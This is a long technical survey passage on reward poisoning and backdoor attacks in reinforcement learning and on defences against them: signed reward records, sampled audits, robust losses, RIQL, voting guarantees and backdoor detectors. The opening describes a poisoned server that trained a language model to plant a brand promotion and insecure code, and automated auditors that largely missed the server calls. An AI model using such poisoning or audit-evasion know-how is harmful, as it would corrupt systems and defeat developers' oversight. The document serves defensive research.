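The server could also add material to its correct answers. In one experiment, the server asked the model to copy a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer. The recommendation itself earned no reward, but it received the same advantage as the correct answer around it. The share of Qwen3-8B's answers that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68% on held-out questions about 3D printers. In another experiment, the added material was insecure code. Among answers in which the model did not call the server, the share with insecure code rose from 6% to 72% on held-out coding questions. That share stayed at 2% in a model without the planted behaviour.

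Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, so that part of the attack failed, but the model still learned to send questions to the server.

#### Whether an audit would find the calls

Two automatic audits of the training transcripts did poorly. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses from the Claude Haiku 4.5 run, none of which was a server call. The researchers then used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. The best version flagged 22 responses, one of which was a real server call, for a precision of 4.5%.

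Precision is the share of flags that were correct, so this figure does not measure how many calls the auditor missed. It is also a rough estimate because only one flag was correct. Lai and colleagues suggest that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably catch the calls. But their final instructions already told the auditor to flag requests to outside addresses, so a developer should test such a reviewer on transcripts with known calls before relying on it.

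## Securing the reward channel and detecting altered rewards

Sandbox tests measure how much damage an attacker could do. In the real run, the developer has to keep attackers away from the rewards and notice if one gets through. A sensible order of work is:

1. Record where each reward came from.
2. Protect the rewards in transit and in storage.
3. Recompute a random sample from a trusted source.
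4. Watch the training statistics for warning signs.
5. Inspect the finished agent.

Recomputing a reward checks directly whether it was altered. Training statistics and the agent's behaviour show only the effects of an attack, and similar effects often have other causes.

### Recording and protecting each reward

A useful record contains the reward; the state, action and next state it belongs to; the machine or person that supplied it; and the version of the code that computed it. The developer should also keep the raw inputs needed to recompute the reward, such as the simulator's saved state and random seed. A list of the records used to train each saved copy of the network also helps. If some of a supplier's rewards later prove false, the developer can return to the last copy trained without them.

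The component that produces the reward can add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An attacker on the connection to the learner then can't change a reward unnoticed. The signature should cover the whole record, because some attacks change which action or step a reward is attached to. Q-Incept rewrites recorded actions, and Wu and colleagues describe an attack that only delays or withholds genuine rewards. Random delays and omissions reduced DQN agents to near-random play in Atari games, and a targeted version made agents take the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the target states. Secure timestamps did not fully prevent the damage. If the signed record includes the exact step, the learner can reject a reward attached to a different step. An attacker could still withhold rewards, so the learner should pause training when a reward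 is missing instead of treating it as zero.

Stored episodes need the same protection. In the SleeperNets attack of Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker edits an episode after it ends, so a secure connection does little good if the episode is then stored in a file that others can change. The source should sign each step as it happens, and the training process should be able to read the log but not write to it.

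A signature shows only that a record hasn't changed since the source signed it. A hostile simulator supplier or a user with a fake account will produce false rewards with valid signatures. The training code and the finished weights need protection too. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes one backdoor that enters through a flawed component and survives full retraining, and another that an attacker can add after training without access to the data.

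### How many rewards to recompute

Suppose an attacker has altered a share p of the rewards and an auditor recomputes n of them, chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered reward is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Share altered | Backdoor attack that used about this share | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | SleeperNets in Highway Merge | 600 |
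| 0.025% | TrojDRL at its lowest | 12,000 |
| 0.003% | BadRL | 100,000 |

The size of the dataset barely affects how small a share of altered rewards an audit can rule out. In TrojDRL's run of 80 million steps, 12,000 checks would cover only 0.015% of the rewards. If all 12,000 pass, the auditor can conclude only that the altered share is probably below 0.025%, which still allows up to 20,000 false rewards.

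Whether an audit is practical depends on how long each check takes. A simulator can recompute 100,000 rewards quickly, and sampling is unnecessary if it can recompute all of them. A person who takes a minute to regrade each answer needs 10 hours for 600 checks and almost 1,700 hours for 100,000.

The formula assumes that the attacker can't predict which rewards the auditor will check, so the auditor should draw the sample after the source has signed the records. It also assumes that the auditor draws each step independently. If the attacker has corrupted every step in 0.5% of episodes, a sample of 600 steps from ten episodes has only a 5% chance of including a false reward.

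The recomputation must also run on a machine the attacker can't reach, using inputs the attacker couldn't change. If it detects only half of the altered rewards, the auditor needs twice as many checks. Honest rewards can also fail to match, because a physics simulator can give slightly different results on different hardware. If 0.1% of honest rewards fail to match and 0.025% of all rewards have been altered, 12,000 checks will produce about 12 false alarms and can be expected to find about three altered rewards. Recomputing rewards from the news site's click log would not expose the fake accounts, so the auditor would also have to check whether the readers were genuine.

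#### Checking rare states more often

When an attacker alters rewards in only a few states, an auditor can detect the attack more easily by concentrating checks on those states. Suppose an attacker has altered 0.003% of all rewards, all in a group of states that makes up 1% of the data. Within that group, 0.3% of rewards are altered, so 1,000 random checks there have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

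An auditor who doesn't know where the false rewards are can draw half of the sample from the rare group and half from the whole dataset. The table shows how many checks this takes.

| Location of the false rewards | Whole sample from all data | Half from the rare group |
|---|---|---|
| All in the rare group | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Spread evenly | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All outside the rare group | 100,000 | 200,000 |

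The split doubles the work at worst and cuts it to a fiftieth at best. States where a wrong action would do the most harm are a good choice for the extra checks, because BadRL's attacker also picks them.

Auditing rewards during training limits how much the agent learns from altered rewards before anyone notices. If the system recomputes a random 1% of rewards as they arrive, an attack that alters 0.5% of them has a 95% chance of being detected within 60,000 steps.

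### Learning from verified rewards

An audit can reveal an attack, but the learner still needs reliable rewards to train on. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies a bandit learner that can use limited verification to see the true reward in any round it chooses. The attacker sees every choice the learner makes and can change any unverified reward, as long as the altered reward stays between 0 and 1.

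One of their methods, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward while it compares the arms. Once the verified rewards identify the best arm with enough confidence, it chooses that arm for the rest of the run and ignores all further rewards, so false ones no longer affect it. The learner's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T, as it would without an attack, however much the attacker changes the rewards.

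The expected number of verifications also grows with log T, and Rangi and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, no method can achieve this regret with fewer in general. For each inferior arm, the learner needs about log T divided by the square of that arm's gap from the best one, so closer arms require more. With a million rounds, this is about 1,400 for a gap of 0.1 and 140,000 for a gap of 0.01, leaving out a constant. On a site with click rates of 3% or 4%, a gap of 0.01 is already large, so full protection could require very many verifications.

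A fixed limit on verifications weakens the guarantee. With N verifications, K arms and an attacker who can change every unverified reward, the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least on the order of T√(K/N). For two arms, a million rounds and 10,000 verifications, that is about 14,000, ignoring a constant factor. With 10,000 true rewards, the learner can't reliably distinguish two arms whose average rewards differ by about 0.01, and the unverified rewards may all be false.

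If the attacker's total change to the rewards is also limited, Secure-BARBAR does better. Its extra regret is at most the smaller of that total and T/√N, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This result covers only attackers who must choose each change before seeing which arm the learner chooses.

Rangi and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning for future work. A bandit learner has to verify only a few averages, but a deep agent needs reliable rewards across a vast number of states and can't stop learning after a short verified phase. Verified rewards can still be used to train a trusted reward predictor, which makes several of the warning signs below more useful.

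### Warning signs during training

A change in the distribution of rewards is the easiest sign of an attack to monitor, but it can also mean that the agent has improved, reached a new level of a game or met a new group of users. An attack may also leave the distribution unchanged. In Ma and colleagues' two-state example, the attack swaps the rewards of 0 and 1, so the dataset contains as many of each as before. Comparing rewards for similar states and actions with a trusted predictor would reveal the swap.

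Tashman and Cherkaoui use a filter that discards a clipped reward if it is more than two standard deviations from the average of recently accepted rewards. They start the filter with ten rewards that they assume are clean. In their simulations, the filter kept the radio system's data rate higher and steadier under an attack that reversed the sign of good rewards. They also studied an attack that shrinks good rewards, but did not report testing the filter against it.

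Such a filter could ruin training on a task with rare rewards. If an agent earns 1 at the goal once in every 1,000 steps and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is about 0.03. The goal reward is then more than 30 standard deviations from the average, so the filter would discard the only reward the agent needs. An attacker can also stay within the limits and slowly shift the average, because each accepted reward becomes part of it.

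#### Errors and disagreement in the critic

Large temporal-difference errors can come from false rewards, but also from unfamiliar states, random rewards or a recent refresh of the target network. A consistent false reward causes large errors only until the critic has learned it. If each visit moves the value a tenth of the way to its target, an initial error of 10 caused by a false reward falls to 3.5 after ten visits and 0.05 after fifty. A predictor trained only on verified rewards never learns the false ones, so its predictions continue to differ from them.

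Some developers train several critics and monitor how much their predictions differ. The predictions usually differ most where data are scarce, so a large difference often means only that the situation is new. A false reward may cause some difference at first, but critics that all train on it will eventually converge on the wrong value. The comparison is more informative if each critic gets its rewards from a different source, such as a separate group of raters.

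*Multi-Environment Training Against Reward Poisoning Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bouhaddi and Adi) compares rewards across several training environments to detect poisoning. The detector divides the observed variance in rewards between environments by the variance expected without an attack, and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. An attacker who can't poison every environment should make rewards differ more than usual between them.

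Suppose five environments should give average rewards of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, which have a variance of 0.5. If an attacker subtracts 5 from one of the 10s, the variance rises to 5.5 and the ratio to 11. If the attacker subtracts 5 from all five, the ratio stays at 1 and the detector misses the attack. It would also miss an attack that changed every reward to 10, because the variance would fall to zero. Since the method already needs the expected reward for each environment, comparing each observed reward with its expected value would catch both attacks.

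The paper gives no measured detection rates and lists experiments as future work. Tashman and Cherkaoui say that their 2024 paper also combines several environments with variance-based detection, and that this requires a lot of computation. Using several environments from one supplier would add little protection, because a hostile supplier could poison all of them.

#### True return and reported return

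The most direct way to detect altered rewards is to compare the learner's reported return with the return recomputed from trusted rewards for the same episodes. This works even if the critic has learned the false reward, because the trusted rewards don't depend on the critic. Reward clipping, normalisation and bonuses that the developers added to speed up learning can make the two returns differ without any poisoning, so both returns should use the same scale and exclude such bonuses.

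But once an agent under the action-evasion attack has learned to avoid the penalised actions, its reported and true returns are almost the same, and both are low. The developer should therefore also compare the true return with that of clean runs. Even this comparison won't detect a target policy that performs well, or a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear.

### Finding and removing backdoors in a finished agent

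An agent can have a backdoor even if the developer's own reward log is correct, for example because someone else trained it. Some defences try to block the trigger without knowing what it looks like. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collect observations from a trusted environment and find the main patterns of variation in them. They then project each new observation onto the "safe subspace" spanned by these patterns before passing it to the agent. If the top left corner of the screen never changes in clean play, none of the patterns involve it, so the projection removes a white square that an attacker puts there.

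They prove that the agent then performs within ε of the best possible return, even with the trigger present, if the number of clean interactions is on the order of

D / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

where D is the number of values in an observation. The proof assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. The guarantee can also require an impractical amount of data. An Atari agent that sees four frames of 84 × 84 pixels has D = 28,224, so with γ = 0.99 and ε = 10 the formula gives 28 billion interactions, leaving out a constant. In practice, far fewer can be enough, and Bharti and colleagues report that the defence worked well in two Atari games.

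The defence's main weakness is its assumption that the trigger lies outside the normal subspace. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) tested the defence in Breakout with two triggers. The defence removed a white 3 × 3 square in the corner but failed to remove a trigger made from the game's own tiles, because that trigger resembles normal play. The paper proposes checking for unusual activity inside the network instead. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses the projection idea to protect agents that control mobile networks, and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states. But it makes the same assumption, so this result doesn't show that eight states would be enough against a trigger that looks normal.

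#### Reconstructing the trigger

The defences BIRD (2023) and SHINE (2024) try to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tune the agent to ignore it. *BehaviorGuard* compares them with projection, ordinary retraining and its own method, which monitors the agent's actions. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes for agents with a TrojDRL backdoor.

| Defence | Breakout, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Space Invaders, no trigger | Space Invaders, trigger |
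|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 445 | 33 | 722 | 114 |
| Projection | 212 | 221 | 282 | 429 |
| Retraining | 435 | 309 | 762 | 752 |
| BIRD | 478 | 404 | 626 | 653 |
| SHINE | 506 | 571 | 880 | 952 |
| Monitoring actions | 465 | 518 | 775 | 783 |

Projection reduced the effect of the trigger but also lowered the agent's normal score by more than half. BIRD and SHINE recovered most or all of the score lost to the trigger, but they worked less well against harder attacks. The next table gives the share of the lost score that each defence recovered, where 1 means a return to the normal score and values above 1 mean the agent scored higher than normal.

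| Attack | BIRD | SHINE | Monitoring actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| False rewards kept within a limited range | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| Trigger spread over four frames | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

BIRD and SHINE rely on unusual rewards to find the trigger, so an attack that stays within the reward range, like the one by Rathbun and colleagues, makes the trigger harder for them to find. SHINE also needed 6.75 hours of preparation before the agent could play, and BIRD needed 1.3 hours, compared with 19 minutes for monitoring actions.

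#### Monitoring the agent's actions

*BehaviorGuard* records the agent's average probability of taking each action in clean runs. During use, it measures how many standard deviations the current probabilities are from those averages. If the deviation is unusually large for five steps in a row, half of the time it replaces the agent's choice with the most common action at the same point in the clean runs.

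A trigger that disturbs the agent for four steps or fewer never activates this rule. Short disturbances can still do serious damage, since in Zhao and colleagues' tests a trigger that appeared every ten steps was enough to make the Hopper agent collapse. The paper leaves for future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep their deviations small, and says that the clean averages may need recalibrating when the environment or policy changes.

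False alarms also matter when few agents have backdoors. The detector's threshold is set to flag 5% of clean runs. If a developer screens one run from each of 1,000 agents and ten have backdoors, it will flag about 50 clean agents, so most flags will be wrong even if it finds all ten. Wu and colleagues note that AD3, an earlier detector that also looks at action patterns, may raise many false alarms in short tasks and is less sensitive to infrequent or targeted attacks. Two other defences from 2026 also work while the agent runs. *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo planning, and *PolicyGuard* works at the level of individual steps.

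#### Triggers made of an opponent's moves

In competitive games, the trigger can be a sequence of moves by the opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) searches for a sequence that makes the agent's rewards collapse. It repeats the search from 60 random starting conditions and reports a backdoor if at least one search succeeds. It then retrains the agent to play properly against the moves it found.

The audit formula applies here too. If each search has about a 5% chance of finding the trigger, 60 independent searches have about a 95% chance of detecting it. Repetition also increases false alarms. If a single search wrongly flags a clean agent 0.1% of the time, at least one of 60 searches will do so about 6% of the time. The method can miss a trigger that works only in rare situations, and because it relies on a collapse in rewards, it may also miss a backdoor that changes the agent's behaviour without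 making it lose.

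## Training methods that limit the damage

Audits miss some false rewards, so a developer also needs a training method that limits the effect of those that remain. Reward clipping limits the size of each reward, while a robust loss limits how much any one record can change the critic's predictions.

### Robust losses

Most critics use a squared loss, which pulls each prediction toward the average of its targets. Suppose an action has ten recorded rewards. Nine are 1, and an attacker has changed the tenth to −99. The average is −9, so one false record makes a good action look bad.

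The Huber loss, named after the statistician Peter Huber, treats small errors like the squared loss but gives large errors much less influence. For an error x and a threshold h, the loss is

x²/(2h) if |x| ≤ h, and |x| − h/2 otherwise

The slope of this loss determines how strongly a record pulls on the prediction. The pull grows with the error until the error reaches h, then stays at 1. With h = 1, the nine genuine records pull a prediction m upwards with a total strength of 9(1 − m), and the false record pulls it down with a strength of 1. These pulls balance at m = 0.89, and would still balance there if the false reward were −9,999.

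The remaining error of 0.11 does not shrink with more data if the attacker keeps altering a tenth of the records. A rival action that always earns 0.95 would still look better than the true best action, so a large action gap protects the learner, as it does in Zhang and colleagues' thresholds. The choice of h also matters, since h = 10 would lower the prediction to −0.11.

The Huber loss fails when false records outnumber genuine ones. Suppose a rare state has three records, and the attacker has changed the reward in two of them from 1 to −99. The prediction settles at −98.5, which is worse than the ordinary average of −65.7. Bootstrapping then passes the error to earlier states. If an earlier state always leads to this one and gives no reward itself, all its targets are near −97.5 with γ = 0.99. None of them is an outlier, so the loss doesn't correct them.

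The Huber loss also reduces the influence of rare rewards that are genuine. An action that earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise is worth 10 on average. With h = 1, the learner would estimate its value at 0.11 and prefer an action that always earns 1.

### RIQL

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) combined the Huber loss with IQL, one of the offline algorithms in the earlier stress tests. IQL trains its policy to imitate the actions in the dataset, weighting each one by exp(βA), where A is the action's estimated advantage and β is a setting. With β = 1, falsely raising the advantage by 2 multiplies an action's weight by 7.4. But false rewards only change these weights, so they can't directly teach the agent an action that isn't in the data. The researchers found that this imitation step explained most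 of IQL's resistance to corrupted data.

Their method, RIQL (Robust IQL), works as follows:

1. It rescales the recorded states so that each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It trains several critics on the targets r + γV(s′), using the Huber loss.
3. For each recorded action, it takes a low quantile of the critics' predictions, such as the second lowest of five.
4. It trains V(s) on these low estimates with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates, so V(s) approaches the value of the better recorded actions.
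5. It computes advantages from the low estimates and trains the policy by weighted imitation.

The low quantile penalises actions whose values the critics disagree about. Suppose five critics value a clean action at 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, and an action with a false bonus at 6, 9, 14, 18 and 23. The second action has the higher average, 14 compared with 10, but its second-lowest estimate is 9 and the clean action's is 10, so the policy favours the clean action. The researchers found that corrupted records received larger penalties than clean ones. This protection disappears if the critics all learn the same false reward and stop disagreeing.

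The paper also proves a limit on how much corruption can hurt IQL, which helps explain the trend but not the size of the damage. The part of the limit due to corruption is

2R/(1 − γ)² × √(Mζ/N)

where R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of records and M, which is at least 1, measures how well the data cover the learned behaviour. The total corruption ζ is twice the summed size of the changes if the attacker alters only rewards. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. The formula already exceeds 100 once the average change is more than about 0.00001 per record.

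### Weighting records by uncertainty

A false reward in a rare state can distort a network's predictions elsewhere, because few genuine records pull the shared weights back. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, reduce this effect by giving unusual records less weight. They divide the squared error of each record by

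σ² = max(1, uncertainty/α)

Here α is a setting. A record's uncertainty is high if two value functions that nearly agree on the dataset as a whole could still disagree strongly about that record. The definition works for neural networks as well as linear critics.

In the simplest linear case, each state-action pair has its own feature, and its uncertainty is one divided by the square root of its number of records. A pair with 100 records has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a pair with one record has an uncertainty of 1. With α = 0.1, the common pair keeps its full weight in the first round, and the rare pair's weight drops to a tenth. Changing the weights changes the uncertainties, so the algorithm repeats the calculation until no σ² grows by more than a factor of two in a round.

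The weights depend on how unusual a state and action are, not on whether the reward looks suspicious. If the values were stored in a table, every record for the same state and action would have the same weight, so the weighted average would equal the ordinary one and the false reward would do just as much damage. Weighting helps when a critic shares its parameters between states. The full algorithm also lowers the estimated values of uncertain actions, which makes the agent less likely to rely on them.

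Ye and colleagues prove that in linear problems, corruption adds a loss on the order of ζd/n, where d is the number of features, n is the number of episodes and ζ is now the total corruption without the factor of two. This matches the best possible dependence on ζ. Ignoring a constant factor, the added loss is about 0.01 with 10 features, 100,000 episodes and a total corruption of 100, on a scale where an episode earns at most 1. An earlier method's bound, which covers a slightly different kind of corruption, gives about 0.32 for the same numbers.

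Setting α requires knowing ζ in advance, but a developer will rarely know how much an attacker has changed. If the attacker alters a constant share of the dataset, the added loss also stays the same as the dataset grows.

### The variational method

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) presented TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. Its value networks predict a distribution of possible returns for each recorded action instead of a single number. Other networks try to reconstruct each recorded state, action and reward from this distribution and the rest of the record. Training with a variational loss, which approximates Bayesian inference, then adjusts the distributions to fit all of this evidence.

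TRACER measures the spread of each distribution by its entropy, H, and multiplies the variational loss for that record by 1/exp(H). A record whose entropy is higher by 1 therefore gets 37% as much weight. The method relies on corrupted records usually producing wider distributions. In one check, using batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, the corrupted half had the higher average entropy in a growing share of batches as training went on. But the attacker had corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states together, so the result doesn't show that entropy would identify records in which only the reward was corrupted.

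### Results when only the rewards are false

Both robust methods built on IQL did well when the corruption affected only rewards. The table gives average scores across three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper), calculated from the TRACER paper's results. Each method trained with four random seeds on the mixed-quality replay data used in the earlier tests. As before, an expert scores about 100.

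| Method | Random noise in 30% of rewards | Reversed signs on 30% of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| MSG | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| MSG with uncertainty weights | 52.8 | 36.4 |
| CQL | 57.6 | 38.3 |
| IQL | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| RIQL | 70.5 | 65.0 |
| TRACER | 70.4 | 65.0 |

Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, so false rewards can't affect it. Ignoring the rewards also gives it a low score on this dataset. MSG is an offline algorithm that uses several critics to avoid uncertain actions. Adding Ye and colleagues' weights greatly improved it, but it still did worse than ordinary IQL.

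When only the rewards were corrupted, RIQL scored 19% higher than IQL under random corruption and 12% higher under adversarial corruption. Its average gains were larger, at 38% and 70%, but those averages also include tests with corrupted states, actions and next states. In a test that corrupted all four at once, the Huber loss was the most important part of RIQL, mainly because it handled false next states. False rewards barely changed the shape of the critic's target distribution in the researchers' measurements, so the low quantile may matter more than the Huber loss against reward poisoning.

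The "adversarial" test in both papers reverses the signs of the rewards, which is usually a weak test, as explained earlier. When Xu and colleagues instead changed the rewards to promote a random policy, IQL lost almost all of its score on the HalfCheetah replay data. RIQL and TRACER also train by weighted imitation, so a developer should try that attack on them before relying on the scores above. Those scores date from 2023 and 2024, so they are of little use for choosing among current methods.

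### Planning for the worst plausible rewards

A learner can sometimes infer from poisoned rewards what the true ones might have been. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume an attacker who makes the smallest change that puts a target policy ahead of every other policy by a chosen margin. They measure the size of the change by its Euclidean norm, as Ma and colleagues also did.

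They illustrate the defence with a single state and seven actions. The attacker wants the agent to choose the fourth action, with a margin of 1, and changes only three rewards:

| Action | True reward | Poisoned reward | Chance that the defended agent picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 7 | 1/3 |
| Fourth (target) | 3 | 8 | 1/3 |
| Seventh | 9 | 7 | 1/3 |

An undefended agent picks the fourth action and gets a reward of 3. The defended agent detects two actions tied just below the top one. An attacker who makes the smallest possible change produces this kind of tie by lowering each strong competing action only as far as the margin requires. The tied actions may therefore be better than they appear, and the top action may be worse.

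This attack also leaves the total of the three rewards unchanged at 22. If the agent chooses among the three actions with equal probability, it earns 22/3, or about 7.3, on average, no matter how the attacker moved reward between them. Avoiding the fourth action would guarantee only 7, because the rewards might be genuine.

In problems with many states, the defence uses linear programming to find the best policy that gives enough weight to the suspected rivals, taking into account how often each policy visits each state. The agent's true return is then at least as high as its return under the poisoned rewards. In a four-state chain, where scores are returns multiplied by 1 − γ, the optimal policy scores 0.34 on the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the attacker's target policy −0.42.

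The first version of the paper, by Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), also gives an upper limit on how far the defended agent can fall short of the best policy. When actions do not affect later states, this limit is roughly half the loss the attack would otherwise cause, plus a correction. In the seven-action example, the limit is 3.7. The defended agent actually falls short by 2.7, and an undefended agent by 7. In some other environments, the defended agent can do worse than the attacker's target policy.

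#### When the assumptions fail

The agent must assume an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the true margin is larger, the defence detects no attack and the agent follows the target policy. If the limit is too high, the agent gives up reward even when there is no attack. Given the true rewards in the example and a limit of 2, the agent would divide its choices between the first and seventh actions and earn 9.5 instead of 10.

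An attacker can also break a tie by changing the rewards slightly more than necessary. If the attacker lowers the first action's reward to 6.9 instead of 7, the defended agent chooses equally between the fourth and seventh actions and earns 6 on average, although the poisoned rewards imply 7.5. Random noise can also hide ties. Banihashem and colleagues found that accepting a looser match when identifying ties helped with noise but could make the defence worse without it.

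The guarantee depends on how the attacker measures the size of a change. It holds for the square-root measure and for the sum of absolute changes. If the attacker minimises only B, the largest change to any reward, no guarantee is possible for some problems. Such an attacker has no reason to leave other rewards alone, so the poisoned rewards can contain much less information about the true ones.

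The method also needs the transition probabilities and a table of states and actions. Banihashem and colleagues tested it on problems with up to 18 states. The worst-case computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of states, so a problem with ten times as many could take 10,000 times as long.

### Choosing the margin against an adaptive attacker

An attacker who sees the defender's assumed margin can choose a larger one. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats this as a repeated game. In each round, the attacker poisons a new set of rewards using some margin, and the defender computes a policy based on the margin it assumes. The defender later learns how well that policy did on the true rewards. The attacker sees the defender's assumed margin and how the defender chooses it, and can change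 the rewards by any amount.

The defender uses Exp3, a bandit algorithm that treats each possible margin as an arm and gradually favours the ones that earn high true returns. Its regret, compared with always using the best single margin, is on the order of

√(T D ln D)

for T rounds and D possible margins. With 10,000 rounds, 20 margins and scores between 0 and 1, that is about 770, or 0.08 per round, leaving out a constant. No defender can improve the √T growth if the true rewards can change adversarially from round to round.

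Nika and colleagues tested this on a task with nine states and two actions. An agent with no defence and one that always assumed a margin of 0.5 kept falling further behind throughout the 10,000 rounds. A third agent ignored the poisoned rewards and used Exp3 to choose directly among all 512 policies, but it began to catch up only very late. The defender with 20 margins learned much faster.

If the true rewards come from a fixed random distribution, a second algorithm learns even faster, with regret that grows only with log T when the attacker keeps the same margin. But it requires the full true reward function and the attacker's strategy after every round. Audits could supply some of the true rewards, but not the attacker's strategy.

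Both algorithms also require the defender to know what kind of attack it faces. A defender who doesn't know the attack method, or who ignores the poisoned rewards, can provably have regret that grows in proportion to T. Even with low regret and the best margin, the agent may fall well short of the best policy.

### Training a learner to expect false rewards

Another option is to expose a learner to attacks during development. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) do this in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* for an in-context learner, a transformer that chooses each action in a new task based on the states, actions and rewards so far, without changing its weights. False rewards that arrive after training still corrupt its learning, because it learns the new task from this history.

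The AT-DPT method starts with DPT (Decision-Pretrained Transformer), which has learned to predict the best action from a history of past interactions. It then runs DPT on 200 tasks, each with its own attacker, and updates the transformer and the attackers after every round. The attackers learn to reduce the true reward, and the transformer learns to predict the best action from the poisoned history.

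In the main test, each task has five arms with average rewards between 0 and 1, and lasts 500 steps. The attacker can add a fixed amount to each arm's reward on 40% of steps. The table gives each learner's total regret under an attack trained specifically against that learner. Choosing arms at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Learner | No attack | Attack trained against it |
|---|---|---|
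| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| A bandit algorithm that trims extreme rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm | 8.7 | 94.3 |

AT-DPT did not protect against an attacker who adapted to the learner's history. Its regret rose to 88.1, about the same as for the standard methods. Training against adaptive attackers reduced this to 37.1 but raised regret without an attack to 21.3, compared with 12.1 for DPT in the same set of tests. AT-DPT also did slightly worse than the standard algorithms when the false rewards were random rather than optimised by an attacker.

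AT-DPT also outperformed DPT under attack in a small grid world, with an average reward of 242 compared with 144. Without an attack, AT-DPT averaged 267, about 13% less than DPT.

This training needs clean practice tasks and the correct action for each one. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of the correct actions with the second-best action, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. The learner also benefits from having trained on typical tasks, so it may be less robust if the real task is unusual.

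### Guarantees from voting

Unlike the methods described so far, *COPA* gives a practical guarantee for a deep agent in offline learning. It assigns each trajectory, such as the record of one episode, to a partition using a hash, a fixed calculation on the trajectory's own contents. It then trains one policy per partition, and the policies vote on each action.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one partition, so it can change at most one policy. Each changed policy can move one vote from the leading action to a rival, which reduces the lead by two votes. Adding or removing a total of K trajectories therefore cannot change the chosen action if its lead is greater than 2K votes.

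Suppose 36 of 50 policies vote to brake and 14 vote to accelerate. Braking leads by 22 votes, so it is safe for K up to 10. Replacing a trajectory counts as both a removal and an addition, because the new version may land in a different partition. Braking is therefore safe when an attacker alters up to five trajectories, no matter how many rewards change in each or by how much.

If an attacker can alter only rewards, a developer could compute the hash from the states and actions alone. An altered trajectory would then stay in its partition and affect only one policy, so the same vote would tolerate ten altered trajectories instead of five.

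The guarantee also holds for data that an attacker may already have poisoned. If the observed lead is greater than 2K and the clean dataset differs from the observed one by at most K additions and removals, the clean dataset would have produced the same choice. That choice can still be bad, since policies trained on clean data can also vote for a bad action.

#### Using votes from several moments

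An attacker may need to change only a few critical choices, such as the last move before a ball reaches the paddle in Pong. If the vote at that moment is 26 to 24, a single changed policy can affect the outcome. *COPA* can also add in the votes from recent states. If the three previous votes were 40 to 10, 40 to 10 and 38 to 12, the total over the four states is 144 to 56. Each policy can shift this lead of 88 by at most eight votes, so the choice is now safe at least up to K = 10.

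This works only if the right action usually stays the same for several steps. In tests with 50 partitions, it improved the guarantees in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, but often weakened them in Breakout and a driving task.

#### A lower limit on return

Even when one action is protected, a change to another can lead the agent into different states, so *COPA* can also calculate a lower limit on the total reward for an episode. It works out which actions the attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting path and takes the lowest total. The calculation requires an environment with a fixed starting state and no randomness, and the number of paths can grow quickly with episode length. In the tests, agents tolerated more poisoned trajectories in Freeway than in Breakout or the driving task.

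#### The price of more partitions

The number of partitions limits the guarantee. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies is safe only for K up to 24, or 12 replaced trajectories, which is 0.12% of a dataset of 10,000. More partitions can raise the limit, but each policy then learns from less data. With 50 partitions, each policy trains on about 200 trajectories, and the system has to run all 50 policies to choose each action.

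The guarantee also applies only to a fixed dataset. Park, Fazel and Dvijotham note in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* that most research on such guarantees assumes an attacker who alters the data before training starts. They develop guarantees against adaptive attacks during training.

### Comparing the methods

A method can help only if its assumptions match the attacker. For example, a few dishonest contributors might stay within *COPA*'s limit, but a dataset supplier who alters every trajectory far exceeds it.

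| Method | Setting | Main assumption | Cost without an attack | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss | Any critic | Most records for each state and action are genuine | Undervalues rare genuine rewards | False records outnumber genuine ones |
| RIQL | Offline | Critics disagree about false records | As for the Huber loss, plus several critics to train | Critics agree on a consistent false reward |
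| Uncertainty weighting | Offline | Total corruption is known and small for the size of the dataset | Unusual genuine records count for less | A constant share of false records |
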